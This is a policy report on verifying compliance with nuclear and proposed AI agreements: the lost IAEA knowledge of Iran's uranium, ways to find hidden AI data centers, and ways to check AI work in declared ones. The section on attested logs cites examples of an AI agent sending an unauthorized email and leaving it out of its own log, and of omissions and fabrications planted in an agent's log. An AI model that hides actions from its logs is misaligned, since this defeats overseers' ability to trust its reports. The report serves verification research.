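On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material at other sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed Fordow and Natanz and hit Isfahan with missiles. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month.

The attacks disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges at the three sites, according to an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The strikes also caused inspectors to lose track of Iran's enriched uranium. On the day Israel attacked, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. Since then,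 the IAEA has been unable to say how much there is or where it is, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

Inspectors lost what they call continuity of knowledge. They cannot weigh every cylinder every day, so they weigh each one once and then rely on seals, cameras and repeated visits to show that nobody has touched it. The measurement stays valid only while this monitoring is uninterrupted.

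The missing stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's benchmark. Iran has already done almost all the work of enriching it to weapons grade. By the formula above, going from 60% to 90% with waste at 20% takes 2.2 SWU per kilogram of product, or about 62 SWU per bomb. One cascade of 164 IR-1 machines could enrich enough for one bomb in under six months. The calculation ignores start-up time and losses, but a hidden plant for this step could be a small fraction of Fordow's size.

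Nobody outside Iran knows whether it still has the centrifuges for a secret enrichment plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021. After Iran removed the cameras in 2022, the agency lost track of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made, and it considers that knowledge impossible to restore (IAEA, 2025). If inspectors return, they can count the centrifuges Iran shows them, but they will have no total to check that count against. The estimate of 22,000 centrifuges covers only the three bombed sites, and Iran may have others elsewhere.

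Outsiders are again monitoring Iran's tunnels without being able to inspect them. In February 2026 the IAEA reported activity at Fordow and Natanz in satellite images but said it could not confirm the purpose without access, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The agency knew Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where it had seen regular traffic. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) lists Fordow as one of several other places where enriched uranium may be buried.

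Isfahan also has an enrichment plant that Iran declared in June 2025 but no inspector has visited. The agency cancelled its first visit because of the attacks and does not know exactly where the plant is. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* puts it inside the tunnel complex. Iran's declaration has not made it possible for inspectors to check the plant.

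### The argument over access

Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information. It continued to let inspectors into undamaged facilities until February 2026, but not into the bombed ones.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel and where they can learn nothing about the missing stock. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that included a plan to dilute the enriched uranium inside Iran under the agency's supervision. Three weeks later Donald Trump declared the memorandum finished, according to the Persian text of the agency's November report, published in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام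 و شورای امنیت* (2026). In September the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years.

Iran argues that the attacks caused the loss of knowledge and that nobody can expect it to describe its nuclear sites to governments that threaten to bomb them again. In November, its ambassador told the board that Iran would judge each inspection request separately and asked whether inspection results could help an attacker choose targets, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* in Al-Ahed News, an outlet sympathetic to Iran. Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that inspections can fully resume only once the attacks and threats stop.

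The IAEA says a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say there is no technical obstacle to a visit by inspectors (The Times of Israel, *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections*, 2026).

Iran's fear of attack is reasonable, since two countries bombed plants that it had declared and opened to inspectors. But declaring Fordow did not reveal its location, because the Americans had found it before Iran wrote its letter. The fear also does not explain why Iran kept inspectors from its enriched uranium in the months between the two wars while admitting them to other sites. Iran may have been hiding the uranium from bombers, keeping it for a weapon or holding it back to bargain with, and refusing access would serve all three purposes. In November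 2026 the agency concluded that it could not verify enough to rule out diversion, but it did not find that Iran had diverted anything.

Even if Iran lets the inspectors return, they may not be able to account for all the uranium. If they dug out the tunnels and found 380 kg of the 440.9 kg, the missing 61 kg would contain more than enough uranium-235 for a bomb. Iran could say that bombs had burst the cylinders. Swipe samples from the rubble might confirm that some gas had escaped, but they probably wouldn't show how much.

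## Proposals since 2023 for finding undeclared AI data centers

No treaty limits AI data centers, so no inspector has yet had to search for one that a state was hiding. Researchers began planning for such a search in 2023. They disagree about how strict an agreement should be, and its strictness largely determines the size of the smallest hidden site inspectors would have to find.

### From known chips to hidden sites

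Baker's 2023 study of nuclear treaties focused on chips that inspectors already know about. Baker assumed that an agreement would cover training on thousands of accelerators, and that mechanisms built into the chips would help show how their owners used them. Baker thought verification would be manageable if governments first developed ways to check chips without exposing private data, and set up a limited inspection system that they could strengthen quickly in a crisis. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Baker also noted that a duty to declare data centers would have a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

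*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) covers hidden sites and lists ten methods, five of which a government could use without the suspected state's permission. It could use satellites to look for cooling equipment and heat, study electricity use, watch customs records for a surge in chip imports, follow large payments, and encourage whistleblowers. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need permission, and the last two need chips that report their own location or use. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that every method can fail, but they do not estimate how often.

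Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Their *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) advises inspectors to track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centers. A covert building may be hard to find, and several small sites may be able to share one training run, but only a few companies can make the chips. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data center and install cameras to show that none leave. Future chips might prove roughly where they are by replying to signals from servers in known places, since a quick reply can only come from nearby. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies.

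More detailed plans followed in 2025. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers separately from checks on known ones. They describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They count satellite images only as a supplement. The chip features and devices still need much research, while interviews and whistleblower programs could start fairly soon. The paper calls the effectiveness of these programs unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

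Also in 2025, Harack and colleagues at Oxford proposed a broad mix of methods, including satellites, power data, interviews, inspections of chip factories and a register of chip locations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the source of this description, compares eight proposals, two of which include no method for finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that most of the effort has gone into stopping violations at sites that inspectors already monitor.

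MIRI's draft treaty is the strictest of the eight proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also rates how well each method would help one state check another, by the size of the hidden site in H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of one H100).

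| Method | What it should reveal | Smallest site for which Scher and colleagues rate it "very useful" |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Large buildings, substations, waste heat | 10,000 |
| Power data | Unusually heavy electricity use | 10,000 |
| Inspections | Whether a suspect building holds chips | 100 |
| Chip sales records | Who bought chips, including secret state projects | 16 |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden chips and prohibited training | 16 |
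| Informants and interviews | Undeclared sites and false reports | None; "somewhat useful" at every size down to 16 |

These ratings rest on judgment rather than tests, and the one for whistleblowers looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues argue that even a carefully compartmentalized state project involves many people, and that some would fear the technology enough to report it. But no senior member of the huge Soviet biological program defected for sixteen years, and a site with 16 chips might need only a handful of staff, which would leave few potential whistleblowers.

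### What Tarmiya's substation could run

For scale, Iraq's hidden enrichment plant at Tarmiya had a 150-MW substation. An H100 accelerator draws about 0.7 kW, but the rest of the server, the network and the cooling need power too. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis has 200,000 accelerators, and the local utility planned to supply it with 300 MW. That is 1.5 kW per accelerator in total, or somewhat more if the site's gas turbines ran at the same time.

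If each accelerator draws about 1.4 kW, Tarmiya's 150 MW substation could run about 107,000 of them, roughly half as many as Colossus has. Newer models draw more power, so the substation could run fewer of them, though each does more computing.

Almost all of that electricity has to leave the building as heat. Electrical resistance in the chips turns it into heat as their circuits switch on and off, and the signals a data center sends out carry a negligible amount of energy. An aluminium smelter, by contrast, stores part of the energy it uses in the metal it ships. Chips that cannot shed their heat must slow down or shut off, so a data center that draws 150 MW around the clock must also continuously remove about 150 MW of heat.

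If cooling water warms by 10 degrees as it passes through the site, the calculation used earlier for Syria's reactor at al-Kibar gives a flow of 150,000,000 / (4,180 × 10), or about 3,600 litres a second, six times as much as the reactor needed. Cooling towers would use far less, around 60 litres a second or more than 5 million litres a day, because they evaporate the water, and each litre that evaporates removes about 2.4 million joules. If fans did all the cooling and the air warmed by 10 degrees, they would have to move about 12,500 cubic metres of air a second.

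Burying the building doesn't change these figures, although it can change where the heat comes out. A data center gives off heat only while it is running, but it has to run to train AI systems. Heat is therefore a more dependable signature here than it was at al-Kibar, which Israel bombed before it ever ran.

### What satellites find and miss

According to the Federation of American Scientists, analysts can look for large data centers in ordinary commercial images by their wide, flat-roofed halls, substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with big circular fans. Counting the cooling equipment at Colossus gave an estimate of 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. Images can also contradict a company's claims. The developer of a data center at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image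 from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

In both cases the analysts already knew where to look. According to the same report, such images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic and some designs have no clearly visible cooling equipment. Wasil and colleagues had called infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed sites. Two years later, the Federation of American Scientists still listed it as a subject for future research, though a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026 can resolve details of about 3.5 metres. Government satellites may resolve finer details, but governments do not publish the results.

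For smaller sites, Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. They rely on a classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Those four ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. No one had tried to hide any of these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on a single study, and that a state that tried to conceal a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s might succeed.

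Cooling equipment is a physical reason to expect a limit in this range. A 10-MW data center fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. At 0.1 MW, the installation fits into a 12-metre container and uses a type of air-conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

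Power data are less useful than overhead images for telling data centers from other industry. A data center's demand is high and steady, but so is that of smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. American officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW, half that of the substation at Tarmiya. A hidden data center of 10 MW or more could therefore pass for ordinary industry in electricity records, even though its cooling towers might reveal it from above.

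Inspectors can still use the records to list places to visit. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data center, and they note that anyone who walks into a data center can recognize it at once. The length of the list depends on how small a data center inspectors need to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. Even with heavy industry added, an inspectorate like the IAEA might be able to visit them all, since the IAEA already covers a comparable number of facilities. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, and a load that small would not stand out among the millions of mid-size commercial buildings in the United States alone.

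### How small a site can be and still matter

Whether a 10-MW limit is low enough depends on what the agreement forbids. Most proposals limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The figures in MIRI's draft imply that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, so a site with N H100s reaches a limit of L operations after L / (N × 10^15) seconds. The table applies this formula to limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from four proposals.

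| Largest permitted training run | 10,000 H100s (about 10 MW) | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations (MIRI's draft) | 1.2 days | 12 days | 4 months |
| 10^25 (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10^27 (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | 3 years | 32 years | Over 300 years |

With a limit of 10^27, any single site that satellites are likely to miss would need more than three years to break the rule. Verification could then rely mainly on satellites, and intelligence services would have time to correct their mistakes. With a limit of 10^24, a site a tenth of the size that satellites are likely to detect could break the rule in less than two weeks. MIRI's draft therefore depends on chip records, informants and inspections to find the sites that satellites cannot.

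A high limit would be easier to verify, but governments that wanted to keep excluding a dangerous capability would have to lower the limit over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. According to a warning from Epoch AI, a research group that maps American data centers, quoted by 404 Media, many sites under 100 MW are also hard to find and could together hold significant computing capacity.

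### A material balance for chips

Tracking chips could avoid some of these problems, because it would follow each accelerator from the factory onward, whatever the size of the building that houses it. The supply chain makes tracking easier because it is so concentrated that a secret factory for such chips is not feasible today. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the essential lithography machines.

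Suppose that companies have made 10 million accelerators and inspectors have accounted for 9.7 million. The missing 300,000 would fill almost three sites with Tarmiya's power supply. But if each count has an error of 2%, the first is uncertain by 200,000 and the second by 194,000. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(200,000² + 194,000²) ≈ 280,000

The gap is barely larger than the uncertainty, so it is weak evidence and would be too small to trigger an alarm in a nuclear inspection. If each count is accurate to 0.2%, the uncertainty falls to about 28,000, and a gap of 300,000 is more than ten times as large.

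Even then, an alarm set at three times the uncertainty would not sound until 84,000 chips were missing. Inspectors could detect the loss of 10,000 only if both counts were accurate to about 0.024%, or one chip in 4,000. Nobody could weigh uranium powder that accurately, but chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so inspectors could in principle know exactly which ones were missing.

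In practice, the errors would come mainly from missing records. Owners resell chips, move them and throw them away. If 3% of the 10 million chips had broken and their owners had scrapped them without reporting it, that alone would explain the gap. Inspectors met this problem in Iraq, which destroyed weapons without witnesses and then could not prove it had done so. MIRI's draft suggests that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction.

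A state that makes its own chips could also falsify the first entry in the balance. UNSCOM could rely on the number of missiles Iraq had imported until it learned that Iraq was building missile engines itself. China's Huawei already makes AI accelerators, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. For now, most of the world's balance therefore depends on records kept outside China. Those records would be much less useful for verifying an agreement signed after China had built a large chip industry.

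### How many chips are missing now

The real balance of AI chips is much rougher than the invented one. Koopmanschap and Barten report Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which it could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. The other 4.5 million include about 1.1 million attributed to China, and they think perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after a closer search. Epoch AI had traced far fewer chips to a location. Its survey of large data centers, which did not try to cover smaller ones, had located sites that hold only 15% of the total.

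Smuggling accounts for part of the gap. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips, enough to use the full output of more than four substations like the one at Tarmiya.

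Epoch AI's estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then corrects for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities and journalists discover, so Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. The two methods give central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000, which are close given how wide both ranges are.

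Two other estimates are not fully independent of these figures. The Center for a New American Security put the number for 2024 alone at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from that estimate and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also modelled its count of dealers on the center's work, so an error in that work could affect all three estimates.

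The range alone spans about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, far more than the 280,000 uncertainty in the worked example. Global estimates like this could not show whether a state had kept back enough chips for one large hidden site.

Smaller balances can be more informative. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia later catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are more than a third of the imports, far too many for a counting error. As with Iraq's growth medium, the import figure came from a foreign supplier, so the buyer could not alter it. The gap does not show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

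Customs records can be compared in a similar way. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries can also record the same trade differently for innocent reasons, so the difference is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling.

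Smuggling these chips broke American export rules, but China does not forbid their sale and could declare them under a future agreement. The estimates matter to inspectors because they show how many chips have already moved through channels that left few records. If China's declaration included none of these chips, inspectors would have good reason to doubt it.

### Which historical tactics would carry over

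Burial would still hide a building's shape and its power cables. Scher and colleagues doubt that any large data center now runs on buried lines, because the digging would take a long time and satellites would see it. However, Iraq buried the cable to Tarmiya, and American analysts still did not know what the plant was for when it was bombed. Satellites now photograph the ground far more often, but an analyst who sees a trench still has to work out what it is for. The tunnels at Fordow raised the same difficulty. Burial would protect a large data center less well than it protected centrifuges, mainly because the data center uses much more electricity and so gives off much more heat. This applies less to a 1 MW site, which gives off little heat.

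Military zones may be a more serious problem. Tarmiya needed no fence because it was inside a military zone, and Syria used the military status of its sites to refuse inspections. Armed forces have lawful reasons to own data centers and keep strangers out of them, so the guards and power supply would not look odd. Scher and colleagues admit that outsiders may learn little about work inside military facilities. An agreement that exempted such sites would leave an obvious place for prohibited work, but one that included them would require access that Russia refused to Britain and the United States in the 1990s.

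A civilian cover story would do little to hide an undeclared data center once inspectors were inside. Iraq could plausibly say the fermenters at Al Hakam were for making animal feed, because that does require them, but no smelter or warehouse needs thousands of AI accelerators. A cover story would be far more useful at a declared data center, where the same chips can do both permitted and prohibited work.

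Disguised purchasing has already spread from weapons programs to AI chips. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company, much as Iraq used its electricity agency to order iron for its enrichment magnets. Iraq could buy crude castings and finish them at home, but most states have to buy finished AI chips because the last steps of production are among the hardest. The seller knows what it has sold but may not know who the final buyer is, so inspectors would need records from dealers and shipping companies as well as manufacturers.

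### Challenge inspections and bans on concealment

Suspicions about a building are of little use unless someone can enter it. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, in which one state demands a visit to a particular site in another. MIRI's draft copies the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied 99 compliance mechanisms in arms control treaties, write that states have not used formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. They give no count of cases, but the IAEA's failure to demand a special inspection in Syria fits the pattern, since its board was divided over the evidence. The problem could be worse for AI, because the two leading countries are themselves great powers. Under MIRI's draft, the council that handles disputes would at first be made up of the United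 States and China, so one member would often judge the other's accusations.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues instead propose triggering inspections automatically. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and an anomaly would lead to an inspection. No state would have to make an accusation, which would remove one political obstacle. But much of the data would come from the state under suspicion, and steady electrical loads of 10 MW are so common that a sensitive trigger would send inspectors to many ordinary factories.

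Larger agreements have rarely protected remote monitoring. In the same dataset, every ban on concealment or on interference with national technical means comes from a two-party treaty. Scher and colleagues borrow such a clause from the 1972 treaty on missile defences for their worldwide agreement. They also cite similar language in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is open to all states, so the Uppsala count may depend on how its researchers classified the texts. But that treaty has never entered into force, so it provides no evidence of how the clause would work among many countries.

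A ban on concealment would let inspectors object to a cover over a cooling plant, for example, without first proving what was underneath. Under such a ban, the false roof at al-Kibar might have been a violation whatever the building was for. Because lawful buildings also have roofs, the agreement would have to specify which kinds of covering it prohibited.

Two-party treaties have generally had stronger verification. In *Trust but Quantify*, also from Uppsala, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how far inspectors may go and whether a state can refuse them. The American-Soviet START I treaty scored highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Treaties on more dangerous weapons averaged only about 14 points more than the others. The paper attributes the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had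 equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. The scores depend on the researchers' choice of weights, and they measure what a treaty provides for, not whether it catches violators. They still suggest that an agreement between the United States and China would be more likely to get strict inspections than a worldwide one.

MIRI's draft would also let states attack chip sites as a last resort, and it lists the 2025 strikes on Iran among its precedents. Those strikes are a poor precedent for verification because they ended the inspections at Fordow and left the IAEA unable to say where Iran's enriched uranium was. Chips are easier to move than a centrifuge plant, and some could survive an attack in unrecorded places. A government that expected such attacks would also have a reason not to declare its data centers.

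### The price of letting inspectors in

Better technology may not make an agreement easier to reach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that the access that reassures one side also exposes the other's secrets. Records of chip use could reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing capacity, or which sites serve its intelligence agencies. The inspected state therefore restricts the data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis makes this worse because a rival can learn more from the same records.

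The accusations against UNSCOM show that this fear can be justified. But Daley's argument applies more to checks on declared data centers than to the search for hidden ones. Inspectors at a suspect building only need to find out whether it contains many accelerators, and they can usually do that by walking through it, without learning what anyone has been computing. This advantage is smallest at military bases, where even a short walk might reveal other secrets and where a hidden data center is most likely to escape notice.

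Daley thinks that how much doubt governments should accept is a political choice. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither side had calculated how many inspections it would take to catch a cheat. They failed to agree on a complete ban and settled for a partial one that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

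Daley recommends that experts from rival states test detection methods together before negotiations begin, so that they at least agree on what the methods can find. Scientists took two decades to do this for detecting nuclear tests. Chip factories, algorithms and data centers are changing much faster than that, so results from today's equipment could be out of date by the time negotiators use them.

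## Detecting prohibited work by AI research agents in declared data centers

A state might be able to break an AI agreement without a secret building, by declaring its data centers, letting inspectors count the chips, and mixing the prohibited work with the permitted work. Outsiders knew of many of the Soviet Union's Biopreparat plants and of Iraq's Al Hakam factory, and the two governments hid only the purpose of these sites.

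Baker and colleagues write that inspectors at a known data center have to establish that the declared computing happened as described and followed the rules, and that the chips did no other large-scale computing. Nuclear inspectors apply the same two tests, correctness and completeness, to a state's declarations of its uranium.

### Why permitted and prohibited work look alike

An accelerator chip mostly multiplies large grids of numbers. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine how an AI model behaves. When a finished model answers a question, which engineers call inference, the chips multiply the text, coded as numbers, by these weights. In training, the chips do similar multiplications, compare the result with the desired one, calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust the weights.

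Training includes steps that inference does not, and these give it a distinct pattern of power use, so inspectors may be able to tell the two apart with a power meter. But training a medical model and training a prohibited one can involve the same steps on the same chips. Baker and colleagues consider measurements such as power use too coarse to enforce a ban on a particular kind of training or a particular use of a model.

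AI research agents make prohibited work harder to detect. An agent working on a prohibited training method reads papers, writes code and interprets results, all of which is inference. A copy of the same model on the next rack could be doing ordinary accounting. Only the agent's experiments need training, and these can be tiny. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic improvements behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these improvements took less than the capacity of eight H100s to develop, or around 10^21 operations. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, the rate implied by MIRI's draft treaty, a data center with 100,000 H100s could perform that many operations in ten seconds.

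Small experiments are not enough to build a leading model, though. Scher notes that many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, so developers also need bigger tests, which are easier to detect.

The IAEA's usual tools are of little help in monitoring chips that are running. Seals are meant for things that should stay closed, cameras would show racks that look the same whatever they compute, and computation leaves no particles to swab. Researchers have instead proposed using attested logs, re-running a random sample of the declared work, and comparing how much work was declared with how much the chips could have done.

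### Attested logs

An attested log relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from data. Changing a single letter of the data gives a completely different fingerprint. When a chip runs a job, its system software writes an entry with the fingerprints of the code, the data and the resulting model. The software adds the fingerprint of the previous entry and signs the entry with a secret key stored in the chip. From time to time, the operator gives the inspectors the fingerprint of the latest entry.

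If anyone later alters or removes entry 57, the fingerprint in entry 58 no longer matches. Inspectors need their own copy. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that without one, they cannot rule out that the operator has rewritten the entire chain.

Tamper-evident logging is a mature technology. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's method for time-stamping documents. A later version, Certificate Transparency, now publicly records billions of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, according to *Right to History* (2026). The same paper reports that a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 kilobytes, so inspectors could check a data center's log without storing a copy of it.

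The chips are less reliable. A signature can be trusted only if the key stays secret and the software that uses it works as intended. Many chips have a feature called secure boot, which is meant to let them start only with approved system software. Baker and colleagues report that developers have already released a limited tool for certifying how a model was made, but they doubt that current AI chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state. In 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security features of this type. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip has left the factory, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

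According to *AI Identity* (2026), inspectors can use hardware to verify remotely that an agent is running specific, unmodified code, but the industry has not broadly adopted any single standard for recording what agents do.

### What Iraq's missing records would have looked like in a log

A tamper-evident log would have helped UNSCOM. If each entry had included a cryptographic hash of the one before it, and copies of the hashes had been kept outside Iraq, inspectors could have detected any entry that Iraqi officials had removed or rewritten.

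A chain of signatures can reveal that log entries were deleted, but it would not have settled what happened to the weapons that Iraq destroyed in secret, because Iraq said there were no records of the destruction. An AI operator that never logged its prohibited work would likewise have an intact chain of signatures.

Zhao proves this with two imaginary histories. In the first, an agent sends two emails with permission and logs both. In the second, it also sends a third email without permission and does not log it. The logs are identical, so an inspector who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both cases. He cannot declare the agent compliant, because he would be wrong in the second case. A log can prove that an operator broke a rule if it contains an authenticated violation, but it cannot prove that he kept the rule, however many clean entries it has.

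A recent experiment by Dai and colleagues, which Zhao cites, had the same result. They planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own control software kept. Checking the chain of fingerprints revealed none of them, whereas a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

Inspectors therefore need a second record that the operator does not write. For UNSCOM, one such record was the sales figures of the foreign companies that supplied Iraq's growth medium. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes creating one at the link between a data center and the outside world. Inspectors' equipment would fingerprint and time-stamp all traffic in both directions. The operator would later have to show, on request, that the declared jobs match that traffic.

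A record of network traffic would be hard to falsify if the inspectors controlled the equipment, and collecting it would not require access to each chip. But it is only indirect evidence of computing.

### Re-running a random sample

A log states that certain code and data produced a certain model. To test such a claim, inspectors can repeat part of the work.

The operator saves the model at regular intervals during training and gives inspectors the fingerprints of each saved version, the code and the data, which commits it to one account. The inspectors then pick some intervals at random. For each, a computer loads the version saved at the start, repeats the declared training and compares the result with the version saved at the end. The two should match closely, but may not match exactly because tiny rounding differences can build up. If they differ by more than this, the operator has to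 explain why.

Inspectors can calculate how many intervals to repeat with the formula the IAEA uses to decide how many drums to weigh. Suppose that an operator declares 10,000 intervals of equal length, that 100 of the declarations are false, and that inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing all of them. They have to repeat 10,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/100)), or 228 intervals, which is just over 2% of the work. With ten false declarations they have to repeat about 2,060, and with only one, 9,000. Inspectors can therefore expose an operator who lies about a substantial part of the work by repeating little of it, but to reliably find one small experiment they would have to repeat most of it.

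The example also assumes that re-running the declared work always exposes a false declaration. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to submit convincing results for work it never did, and they list better tests for this as an open research problem. A true declaration may still describe prohibited work, so a person or an automated system also has to check the code and data for compliance. Re-running also tests only the work the operator has declared.

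Neither side would want the work repeated on computers that only the other side controls. The operator could rig its computers, and the inspectors could use theirs to steal the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data center that both sides trust. In the version that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply and secure the chips, while the operator controls what information leaves the building and might release only a "pass" or "fail".

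Scher and Thiergart called such a facility "a tall order" in 2024, and Baker and colleagues list building one among the tasks still to be done. Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include re-running. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules on computing in data centers could not be verified if governments adopted them today, but could be after five years of serious effort. Governments would have to start that work well before they sign an agreement.

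### A material balance for chip-hours

The third check compares declared work with the data center's capacity, which can provide evidence of undeclared work. It is a material balance like the one for chips, except that it accounts for computing time.

Inspectors first calculate the total chip-hours from the number of chips in the building and the hours each was switched on. To find how many are unaccounted for, they test a sample of the job declarations and then subtract the chip-hours that the declared jobs needed. Baker and colleagues describe signs of hidden work that sensors could reveal: declared jobs that seem to run unnecessarily slowly, chips that draw more power than those jobs need, and patterns of power use that do not match the jobs.

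A data center with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The table shows what share of that capacity different amounts of prohibited work would use, again assuming each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second.

| Prohibited work | Operations | Chip-hours | Share of the month's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small research experiment | 10^21 | 280 | 0.0004% |
| Training run at the limit in MIRI's draft | 10^24 | 280,000 | 0.4% |
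| Training run at the limit of Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 2.8 million | 4% |
| Training run at the limit of Miotti and colleagues, and of Aguirre | 10^27 | 280 million | 390% |

With the highest limit, a violation would take the whole data center almost four months, so inspectors could hardly overlook it. With the lowest, the balance would have to be accurate to better than 0.4%, and no plausible balance would reveal the small experiment. Baker and colleagues mention that the speed of Meta's chips varied by 1–2% with the time of day while it trained Llama 3. Inspectors could correct for some of this, but ordinary variation could easily exceed the quantity they are looking for.

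The balance also depends on how efficiently the operator uses its chips. In training, engineers commonly get only about half of a chip's theoretical maximum performance. If inspectors assumed a low figure, an unusually efficient operator would have spare capacity missing from the accounts. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a high figure. An honest but inefficient operator could then not account for all its hours, so they propose that inspectors help it become more efficient.

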